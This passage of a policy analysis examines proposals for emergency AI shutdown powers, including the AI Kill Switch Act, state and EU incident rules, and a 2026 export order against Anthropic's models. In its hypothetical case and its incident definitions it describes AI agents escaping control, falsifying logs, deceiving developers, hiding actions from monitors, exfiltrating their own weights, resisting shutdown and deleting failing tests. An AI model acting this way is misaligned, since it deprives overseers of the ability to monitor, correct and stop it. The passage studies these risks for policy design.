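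The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for violating the Act's general rules and $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so it could not afford to defy an order for long. But a developer that earns more than $20 million a day ($7.3 billion a year) from the affected model would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court, which may be the stronger threat.

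H.R. 9917 would give covered companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is too slow for an emergency. Zhang and colleagues list several shorter deadlines. California already requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a two-day limit for incidents that seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. Under H.R. 9917, a Secretary who had to act on the first day would probably rely on victims, journalists or a company that chose to report early.

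In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, although by then Democrats will control the House and Lieu will chair their caucus.

### Who the Act would leave out

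The Act targets companies that both operate a large model and sell access to it. Its definitions apply to the companies an AI depends on roughly as follows.

| Company | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developer selling access to its own large model | Yes, above the revenue threshold | It operates the model and offers it to others |
| Cloud company selling access to another developer's model | Possibly | It may operate the service and earn enough from it |
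| Cloud company renting out computers | No | Its customer operates the model |
| Colocation operator | No | It supplies space, cooling and power |
| Network carrier or internet exchange | No | It carries traffic |
| Electric utility | No | It supplies power |

A shutdown order can indirectly reach infrastructure that a covered company owns. A developer with its own data centers has to obey the order by whatever means work, including cutting their power. If the developer rents its computers, the order binds the developer but not the company that owns them.

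In the colocation case, the firm that runs the rogue agent is mid-sized and almost certainly earns less than $500 million from it. The developer is probably covered but cannot control the agent. The colocation operator can control it, but the Secretary cannot order the operator to act. The fine would not help with the five hosting companies either, because it does not apply to companies that only rent out machines. H.R. 9917 fixes the recipient of an order in advance, which works for a model on its developer's own service but not for one that has escaped.

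The Secretary might try to cover hosting companies through the yearly update of definitions. The bill requires the Secretary to weigh factors including the burden on small businesses, how capable a system is and how its weights are made available. None of the listed factors concerns landlords or utilities, and a company covered this way could argue in court that Congress never meant to include it. An amendment letting the Secretary order any company to disconnect a named set of machines would be more reliable, but it would also give the Secretary much more power to shut systems down.

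### Other bills and California's plan

Feldgoise and colleagues mention two further kill-switch proposals in Congress, Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Tom Kean. A different bill, the FRONTIER Act, would, as introduced, stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published an outline on November 19 that would let states keep stricter laws, though new bill text has not followed.

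California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024 and revived the idea in an executive order on September 18, 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not require anyone to build one (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, would require companies to prepare verified containment protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Johnson reports that the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system itself. The recommendations would also cut the general deadline for reporting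 critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

California's plan is closer to a joint protocol than H.R. 9917 is, in that the company writes and tests its response first, and the order is a backup in case it refuses to act. But the duties Johnson and the governor's office describe fall on AI companies, with no separate role for data center landlords, carriers or utilities. A state order would also be hard to enforce against a host in another state. None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

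### Britain and China

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The objection quoted in the title is that a country can switch off the systems on its own territory and still be vulnerable to those built in the United States.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Human oversight could eventually include shutdown powers, but a G20 statement of principles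 would not give anyone the authority to disconnect servers.

Zhang and colleagues give infrastructure a more definite role in their proposal for China, an updated version of the 2025 paper *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases, and they assign AI measures to each:

- **Prevention and preparedness.** Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit to a safety measure for each one. They share information about threats and open a dedicated channel to the authorities.
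- **Monitoring and early warning.** Developers test their models regularly and watch for suspicious requests. Computing providers, with help from the authorities, watch their clusters for signs that an AI is copying itself.
- **Response and rescue.** Developers restrict or suspend the model, and computing providers cut off the hardware it needs in order to spread.
- **Recovery and reconstruction.** Investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and companies, computing providers and agencies rehearse past incidents and near misses together.

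This is one of the few plans in which computing providers both look for the problem and act on it. However, Zhang and colleagues compare their main interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so they give little detail about the response phase. They do not say what evidence should make a provider act or who would give the instruction. The plan gives carriers and power companies no role. The measures they want regulators to make compulsory are the developers' capability tests and safety policies.

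China has already restricted one AI agent quickly. After the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators limited its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of concerns about data security. The regulators had direct authority over these users, who had no reason to hide. Finding every copy of an agent that had escaped onto private machines would be harder.

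### Using an order to start a private protocol

Supporters of private agreement can reply that companies still have to carry out a government order. The German broadcaster DW notes that even if H.R. 9917 passes, it will rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Technicians have to find the right machines, and a fine for disobedience will not help if nobody has rehearsed the shutdown. Officials also depend on companies for evidence, as they did in the RAND Europe exercises.

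Contracts also have some advantages over laws. A cloud company with data centers in thirty countries can sign one agreement that covers them all, whereas an American order may not bind a host abroad. Contracts can also be in place sooner. According to TechTarget, some companies are already adding terms similar to a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors, before any law requires it.

These replies are good reasons to prepare privately, but they don't solve the problem of a company that refuses. The two approaches can be combined if the companies agree on the steps and a public official has the power to start them. H.R. 9917 would allow this. The Secretary would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of enactment, and these could include a model protocol for infrastructure providers. The Secretary could also order actions beyond the four basic capabilities, such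 as requiring a developer to activate a protocol it has already joined.

In the colocation case, the Secretary would send the order to the developer, which would pass it to the duty desk. The desk would confirm with CISA that the order is genuine. The Act does not cover the colocation operator, but the operator would have promised in the protocol to treat a confirmed order as a declaration of emergency, and its lease would allow it to disconnect a tenant on that basis. The operator would be acting on a public official's finding instead of a stranger's accusation. Its duty would still come only from the contract, so an operator that had never joined the protocol could ignore the order without being fined. Congress could encourage operators to join by protecting members from lawsuits when they follow a confirmed order in good faith.

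Waiting for the Secretary to consult two other officials could use up the short period in which an escaped system is still easy to contain. The protocol could let members isolate a few machines on their own authority for, say, 24 hours, after which the isolation would lapse unless an official confirmed it. Any broader measure would need an order from the start. Members would have to notify CISA as soon as they isolate anything, because an official who first hears of the incident 15 days later could not confirm the isolation before it lapsed.

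The order and the protocol could conflict when the system is restarted. The members' investigators might conclude that the alarm was false while the order was still in force, and the operator could be ready to reconnect a tenant whose model the developer was still forbidden to run. H.R. 9917 has no procedure for lifting an order, so Congress would have to add one. Preferably, each order would have an expiry date that the Secretary could extend only by presenting new evidence.

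## The case against a shared shutdown power: misuse, pressure and attack

An expiry date limits how long a bad order can last, but some critics would rather not create the power at all. They expect officials to use it against companies they dislike, companies to use it against rivals, and attackers to try to trigger it. Much of their evidence comes from June 2026, when the US government got Anthropic to switch off two AI models worldwide about a day after hearing of a flaw in one of them.

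### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies computing to Anthropic and has invested at least $13 billion in it, soon found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

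The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff.

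The order did not cover American users, but by about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which it assumed was the reason for the directive.

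The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

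The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos again on June 26. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. DW reports that the department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer suing over the order, points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and includes no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

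### An order without a standard

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department has mostly used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick also relied on the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

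Answering a user's prompt probably does not "release" a model in this sense. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that users never see the weights or source code, and that the department itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The regulation cited in the letter also concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, while the order applied to foreigners from any country.

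Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal authority at least plausible. In the Lawfare article, he objects more strongly that no standard governed how the department used it. He calls the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts", and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the federal government is going to switch models on and off. The department's export-control chief later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

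No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Supporters of a shutdown law draw the opposite lesson from the same events. Representative Lieu argues that officials had no risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu writes. This is a good argument for writing the procedure down, but a new procedure would restrain officials only if they could no longer use the older, vaguer power instead.

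In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) doubt that lawmakers have worked out the procedure, objecting that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill does name an official and list the incidents that allow an order, but it is less specific about what the official may shut off, requiring only that the action be proportionate. A joint protocol would have to be more exact, because data center technicians need to know which systems to disconnect.

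### Use against a disfavored company

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the June order arrived. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. In February and March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Fortune (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the record justifying the measures as "slim".

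Several facts suggest that the June order continued this pattern. Hegseth celebrated it publicly, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. In September, after Anthropic had made its commitments, Lutnick sounded more like he was rewarding obedience than reporting a finding about a model's safety. He told an interviewer, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

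There is also evidence that the export letter was not retaliation. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the same process. The government also lifted the order within three weeks, after Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. The August ruling concerned the Pentagon's designation, not the export letter, so the motive for the letter remains unproven.

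An article in War on the Rocks argues that a structured process is needed even when the evidence is sound. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that the law should treat like cases alike, so a danger that justified a letter to one developer should have led to letters to others with similar models. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the government applied the same rule to everyone. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a congressional letter asking the department what principled distinctions it was drawing, if any.

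A joint protocol could make this danger worse. In June, the government had to act through Anthropic, which argued for most of a day and then told the public what had happened. If a protocol had existed, officials could have bypassed the company and asked its cloud hosts and network carriers to cut it off. Those companies would have known less about the model and had less reason to argue.

The best protection is to limit the protocol to loss of control. Under RAND's definition, the Fable jailbreak would not qualify, because the fear was that people would misuse a model its developer still controlled. Members would have had a written reason to refuse. Officials could still describe misuse as loss of control, so someone with technical knowledge would have to confirm the facts before anyone acted. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined Fable's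 original and improved safeguards and agreed both were extraordinarily strong. If Lutnick had needed their opinion first, the letter might never have gone out.

### Use against a competitor

Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, a supplier to it and a competitor that developed its own models. At least five other companies also called senior officials about Fable on June 11 and 12. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every new vulnerability, regardless of who reports it.

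Amazon probably did not intend to hurt a rival. It stood to lose a great deal of money if Anthropic failed, it had told Anthropic about the flaw, and Jassy stressed to Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading model were a concern. If so, a company can set off a worldwide shutdown even with an honest report, which should worry anyone designing a duty desk. The desk would get much of its evidence from companies like Amazon because they understand the models best, and many of them would gain customers if a competitor went offline.

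In 2021, Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, accused Amazon of favoring another customer. Amazon had suspended Parler's hosting after the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, with little more than a day's notice. Amazon said Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, claiming Amazon had broken its contract and conspired to help Twitter, a larger competitor that was also an Amazon customer. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. She found little evidence of a conspiracy, and the contract allowed immediate suspension. Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued in a state court instead.

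The ruling was preliminary, but it left Parler without help in January, when it needed it. Another hosting company got it back online in February. A customer that one host drops unfairly can usually move to another, but a joint protocol would make several hosts act together. This is a serious problem, because the same protocol that is meant to keep an escaped AI from finding a new host would also block a company that the members had wrongly cut off.

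A partial solution is to let competitors report a danger but not vote on the response. For example, a cloud company that sells its own AI models could send evidence about another developer's agent, but the desk would need approvals from people with no stake in either company. Antitrust law may also punish a shutdown meant to hurt a rival, but only long afterwards.

### Pressure to act "voluntarily"

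In the United States, a customer can challenge a government order in court, but has a much weaker case against a company that appears to have acted voluntarily. Officials can therefore avoid legal limits by asking a company to act instead of ordering it to.

The best-known precedent is from December 2010, when WikiLeaks was publishing secret US diplomatic cables from Amazon's servers. Amazon removed the site after staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted the company to ask about it. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason, saying WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service by publishing material that it did not own and that could endanger people. WikiLeaks moved to European hosts and did not sue Amazon, so no court examined whether the senator's office had caused the removal. Payment companies also cut WikiLeaks off, and in 2013 Iceland's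 Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to resume processing donations.

US courts have since set some limits. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. Officials may still use persuasion, and a customer may struggle to prove that they went further. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court turned away people who claimed that officials had pressed social networks to remove their posts, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure caused the removals. An AI company would also have to show that a shutdown restricted speech at all.

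In June, officials first asked informally, and wrote the letter only after Anthropic refused. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also cites a report that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Herrera and Nolan describe an earlier case in which the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic said it quickly did so. The request may have been justified, but the customer had no order to appeal.

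A protocol would make such requests easier to accept, because an official could ask members to "activate the protocol", which sounds more responsible than asking them to drop a customer. Companies that depend on government contracts or licenses might feel unable to refuse. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the June events told Axios.

The members could agree to treat a phone call from an official like a report from a hospital, with the desk verifying it and looking for evidence. Any request for action would have to be in writing and cite the official's legal authority. These rules would help most with the 24-hour isolation that the combined scheme lets members impose without an order, because officials would find that step the easiest to exploit. Members should need new evidence and a formal order to repeat an isolation, so that a series of them cannot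 become a permanent ban.

### Attacks on the switch itself

Other critics think a shutdown mechanism would be dangerous even if everyone in charge of it were honest. The Washington Examiner essay *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), written by lawyers and technologists, opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. It argues that a required switch would not solve this problem and would create new risks for the infrastructure the economy depends on. It recommends rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

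CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares an AI kill switch to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government a way in. Within a year, researchers found a serious flaw in that access feature. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since Clipper threatened the secrecy of messages while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. But the ability to switch off AI agents becomes more valuable to an attacker as banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on them.

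The criticism is strongest against a central switch that can stop many companies' systems at once, because an attacker would need to break into only one place. It is weaker against a protocol that leaves each company in control of its own equipment, because that would add no new way to turn a machine off. Anthropic took two models offline in under five hours in June without any switch required by law, and a colocation operator can already unplug a tenant. The protocol would still create a new weakness, because many companies would have promised to obey the same kind of message.

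An attacker could forge the message that triggers a shutdown or take over the desk that sends it. An attacker could also cause a real alarm by hijacking a competitor's or an enemy's AI agent and making it behave as though it had escaped. Checking the sender would not help in that case, because the report would be genuine.

Having a person at each company decide whether to act on a shutdown message gives members a chance to notice that something is wrong. This safeguard could become harder to maintain. Goryachev (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to work toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A mistaken shutdown within OpenAI would affect only its own systems, but if other companies' equipment responded automatically to the same signal, the companies would in effect have built the central switch that the critics fear.

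### Safeguards and the time they take

The members could adopt seven safeguards against these dangers. No joint protocol exists to test them on, so the delays below are rough estimates that assume trained staff are on duty.

| Safeguard | Main danger reduced | Delay before the first disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by two of three independent people | Misuse by one member, a hijacked desk | 15 to 30 minutes |
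| Authenticated messages | Forged alarms | Seconds for a signature, 5 minutes for a call back |
| Narrow written grounds | Use against a disfavored company or a competitor | 5 to 10 minutes to check |
| Automatic expiry | Any misuse that would otherwise continue | None |
| Prompt outside review | Misuse by officials or members | None if it comes afterwards, possibly days if it comes first |
| Public reporting | Informal pressure | None |
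| Compensation | Use against a competitor | None |

Together, these safeguards would add less than an hour, as long as the outside review comes afterwards. The June shutdown had none of them, yet it took about nine hours from the government's 1 p.m. call until the models were offline. Most of that time was spent arguing, and clear grounds might have shortened the argument. An hour could still be too long for an AI that is copying itself, so the 24-hour isolation should need only one approval and an authenticated message.

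Requiring several approvals does not have to slow the protocol. Suppose an attacker or a competitor has a 5% chance of tricking any one approver, and each approver is 90% likely to answer within 15 minutes. If any two of three approvers must agree, the chance of a wrongful shutdown falls from 5% with a single approver to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, and the chance that enough approvers answer in time rises from 90% to 97%. Requiring all three would cut the risk of a wrongful shutdown to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that all three answer in time is only 73%.

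These figures are invented, and they assume that the approvers fail independently. One government could pressure all three at once, so at least one should be outside that government's reach. In an American case, that approver could be the British government's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before release.

Authentication shows who sent a message, but not whether the sender is honest or under pressure. It also fails if an attacker steals the signing key, so the receiving company should call back on a separate line. Written grounds for a shutdown can be too narrow. According to CyberScoop, the AI Kill Switch Act exempts incidents during structured testing, even though the recent agent break-ins that led to the bill happened during such testing.

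If the June order had expired automatically after seven days, the Commerce Department would have had to defend it again on June 19, after Anthropic's engineers had gone to Washington to present their side. With automatic expiry, however, a dangerous system could come back because an official missed a deadline. In confirmed cases of loss of control, the shutdown could continue while a reviewer decides, but only for a short, fixed period.

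The reviewer would need to rule faster than a court. Legion sued 11 days after the June order and had no ruling when the order ended a week later. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is already through the courts, which are far too slow for the first hours. The members could instead appoint a standing panel of judges and engineers that would be contractually required to rule within 48 hours of a disconnection and could order members to reconnect the customer. Its decision would not bind a government acting under its own laws.

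Public reporting is the only safeguard in the table aimed mainly at informal pressure. The public learned of the June order from Anthropic, not from the government. Members could promise to disclose every activation and official request within a month, including requests they refused. They could leave out technical details that would help an attacker, and wait longer if an escaped system might still be running.

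Compensation would give members a reason to report carefully. If the panel finds that a member knowingly made a false accusation, that member should pay the damages itself. The members' mutual insurance fund should pay for honest mistakes, since companies that feared a large bill might keep quiet about real dangers. The fund should also cover customers of the company that was shut down. In June, hospitals, law firms or software companies that had built products on Fable would have lost service through no fault of their own, and the letter that ended the ban gave them no protection against another ban.

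## Defining a trigger and keeping false alarms rare

A fund that compensates customers for mistaken shutdowns would soon run out of money if mistakes were common, so the members of a joint protocol need a trigger that fires in a real emergency and rarely otherwise. Lawmakers in Congress, California, New York and the European Union have tried to define a serious AI incident. Only the bill in Congress connects its definition to a federal shutdown order. The other rules mainly cover what developers must report, but a protocol could borrow their wording.

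### What existing rules count as an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has the broadest definition. Besides deaths and economic damage, a "covered incident" includes an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor. It also includes loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples range from disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting to gaining unauthorized access to the system's own weights.

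This definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of danger. Read literally, it could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. RAND's definition would exclude that agent because the consequences could not be catastrophic. Under the bill, only the requirement that the response be proportionate would stop the Secretary of Homeland Security from ordering a shutdown in such a case.

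The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. Some exclusion is necessary, because otherwise it would count as an incident every time testers made a model misbehave. But the bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming, and it does not define "other structured testing". If an agent broke out of a test and into another company's computers, its developer could argue that the test was still going on. A protocol could avoid this dispute by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

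California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the term "critical safety incident". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, three of its four categories require actual harm:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as an unsupervised cyberattack, on a scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage

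The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. The law does not define loss of control.

SB 53's testing exclusion is narrower than the federal bill's. It excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so deceiving the developer during an unrelated test could still count. This seems a better rule, because deception that nobody was trying to provoke is much more informative.

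New York's RAISE Act has the same four categories. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It differs from California's law in how much evidence starts the reporting period. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report after learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's general 15-day period begins when the developer discovers the incident.

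The European Union has two sets of rules. For AI systems in high-risk uses, the AI Act lists the outcomes that make an incident serious, which the law firm Latham & Watkins summarizes as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Every outcome on the list is a harm that has already happened, although the European Commission says the duty to report these incidents aims to detect risks early.

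The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, and it can apply before anyone is hurt. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. These include "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, in which the model itself or an unauthorized person accesses the weights in secure storage or moves them out. The developer has five days to report after becoming aware that its model was involved, and suspecting that a causal link is reasonably likely is enough. A near miss, which the code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, does not trigger the five-day deadline, but developers include data on near misses in their reports on actual incidents.

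In the colocation case, these definitions would apply at very different times. Under the federal bill's definition, an incident has occurred as soon as the agent sends falsified logs to the firm that runs it. Under the EU code, the developer's five days begin only when it learns that its model is involved, which could take weeks. The California and New York laws count only deception of a frontier developer, which the firm may not be, so their definitions might not apply until someone is injured or the damage passes $1 billion.

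### Harm, behavior and access

These definitions mix evidence of harm, behavior and access. The kind of evidence used affects how early a shutdown trigger can fire and which companies can see that it has fired.

| Evidence | Examples in existing rules | When it appears | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Ten deaths or $100 million in damage (AI Kill Switch Act); death or injury from loss of control (California, New York) | After the damage, sometimes long after | Victims, hospitals, insurers, police |
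| Behavior | Hiding actions from a monitor (AI Kill Switch Act); deceiving the developer (California, New York) | Often before any harm | The developer or the firm running the model |
| Access gained | Reaching its own weights (AI Kill Switch Act, EU code) | Usually before copies spread | Whoever stores the weights, owns the machines or issued the credentials |

Harm is the most certain evidence, although investigators can still be wrong about whether an AI caused it. It is also the last evidence to appear. An AI that copies itself may be on thousands of machines before anyone has added up $100 million in damage, so a trigger that requires this much harm would usually come too late for easy containment.

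A trigger based on behavior can give the earliest warning, but it would probably cause the most false alarms because someone has to judge what the system was trying to do. If an agent's summary of its work leaves out a failed attempt, the agent may be concealing something or just being brief. Usually only the developer or the firm running the model can read the records needed to decide, so a data center operator would have to take their word for it.

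Access is easier to check because the questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a weights file has left secure storage or whether an account exists that no employee requested. The company that has to act can often verify part of this evidence on its own equipment, which makes access the most useful basis for a joint protocol. But existing rules name only access to weights. The agent in the colocation case breaks into hundreds of organizations without necessarily touching its own weights, so a protocol should also cover access to computing power and credentials.

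A workable trigger might read: "An AI agent holds model weights, computing power or credentials that no authorized person gave it, and the company running it cannot show within 30 minutes that it has regained control." Agents may pick up stray passwords fairly often, and the 30-minute condition would stop most such events from becoming emergencies. To show it had regained control, the company would have to use evidence that the agent could not have altered. Otherwise, the firm in the colocation case would rely on falsified logs and sincerely report that everything was fine.

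The unauthorized access alone could still justify a warning. Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary Chinese framework with two levels, written by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. Its "yellow lines" are early warning signs that call for more protection and oversight, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risks. Both concern what a model can do, so a model may cross one long before any emergency. A shutdown protocol could apply the same two levels to events, with unauthorized access as the yellow line and failure to regain control as the red line.

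This wording would miss an AI that does great damage with access it already has, as well as the accidents Gruetzemacher describes, in which several AI systems set one another off. Limits on measured quantities, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, would suit such accidents better.

### When an alarm justifies a shutdown

Even a well-written trigger will sometimes fire by mistake, so the members need to decide how likely an emergency must be before they act. A simple rule is to shut down if

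p × q × L > C

where p is the probability that the emergency is real, q is the chance that a shutdown would work, L is the loss it would avert, and C is the cost of the shutdown. Dividing both sides by q × L gives the lowest probability that justifies acting, which is C/(q × L).

Suppose a broad shutdown costs $5 billion and would avert a loss of $500 billion. If it is certain to work, the threshold is 5/500, or 1%. All the figures in this example are invented, but they show why a 1% threshold can be surprisingly hard to reach.

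Suppose a real emergency happens on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. A detector detects 95% of emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, it will produce about 100 false alarms and, most likely, one real alarm. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 0.95/(0.95 + 99.99), or about 0.9%.

That is slightly below the 1% threshold, so the members should not carry out a broad shutdown on this evidence alone. Almost all of the alarms would be false, even though the detector would be right on 99% of ordinary days. A broad shutdown at every alarm would cost about $18 billion a year and avert expected losses of about $17 billion.

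The result depends heavily on how common emergencies are. If one happened every 1,000 days, about 9% of alarms would be real, and acting on every alarm would be worthwhile. Nobody has enough experience of catastrophic loss of control to know which rate is closer to the truth.

The threshold also rises as q, the probability that a shutdown works, falls. It is 2% if q is 50% and 10% if q is 10%. If q is below 1%, a shutdown is not worth the $5 billion even if an emergency is certain. An AI that has already copied itself to machines outside the members' control could bring q down that far. Members need at least a rough estimate of how well cutting computing or power would work before they can choose a threshold.

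A milder measure needs much less evidence. Suppose that disconnecting one customer's machines costs $100 million, including compensation, and has a 50% chance of averting the same loss. The threshold is then $0.1 billion/(0.5 × $500 billion), or 0.04%, so a single alarm with a 0.9% chance of being real is enough to justify the measure. This supports a graduated response, in which the members isolate a few machines on one detector's alarm and require stronger evidence for anything broader.

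The rule can also help members decide whether to check an alarm before acting. Suppose a 30-minute check would settle whether the emergency is real, but waiting would reduce q from 90% to 80%. Checking first would add p × 0.1 × $500 billion in expected losses from the delay, but save (1 − p) × $5 billion by preventing a shutdown when the alarm is false. It is better if p is below about 9%. Above that, members should act immediately and investigate afterwards. A slower or less reliable check would be worth less.

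L is the weakest part of the calculation. If the loss could be $5 trillion, the threshold for a broad shutdown drops to 0.1%, and the members should act on every alarm. Someone who thinks human extinction is possible could justify a shutdown on almost no evidence. The members are unlikely to agree on the true value of L, but they could agree on a figure for each grade of incident and review it every year.

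L and C should also include everyone's losses. A cloud company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high, because it bears much of the loss from disconnecting a customer but gets only a small share of the benefit.

### Agreement among several detectors

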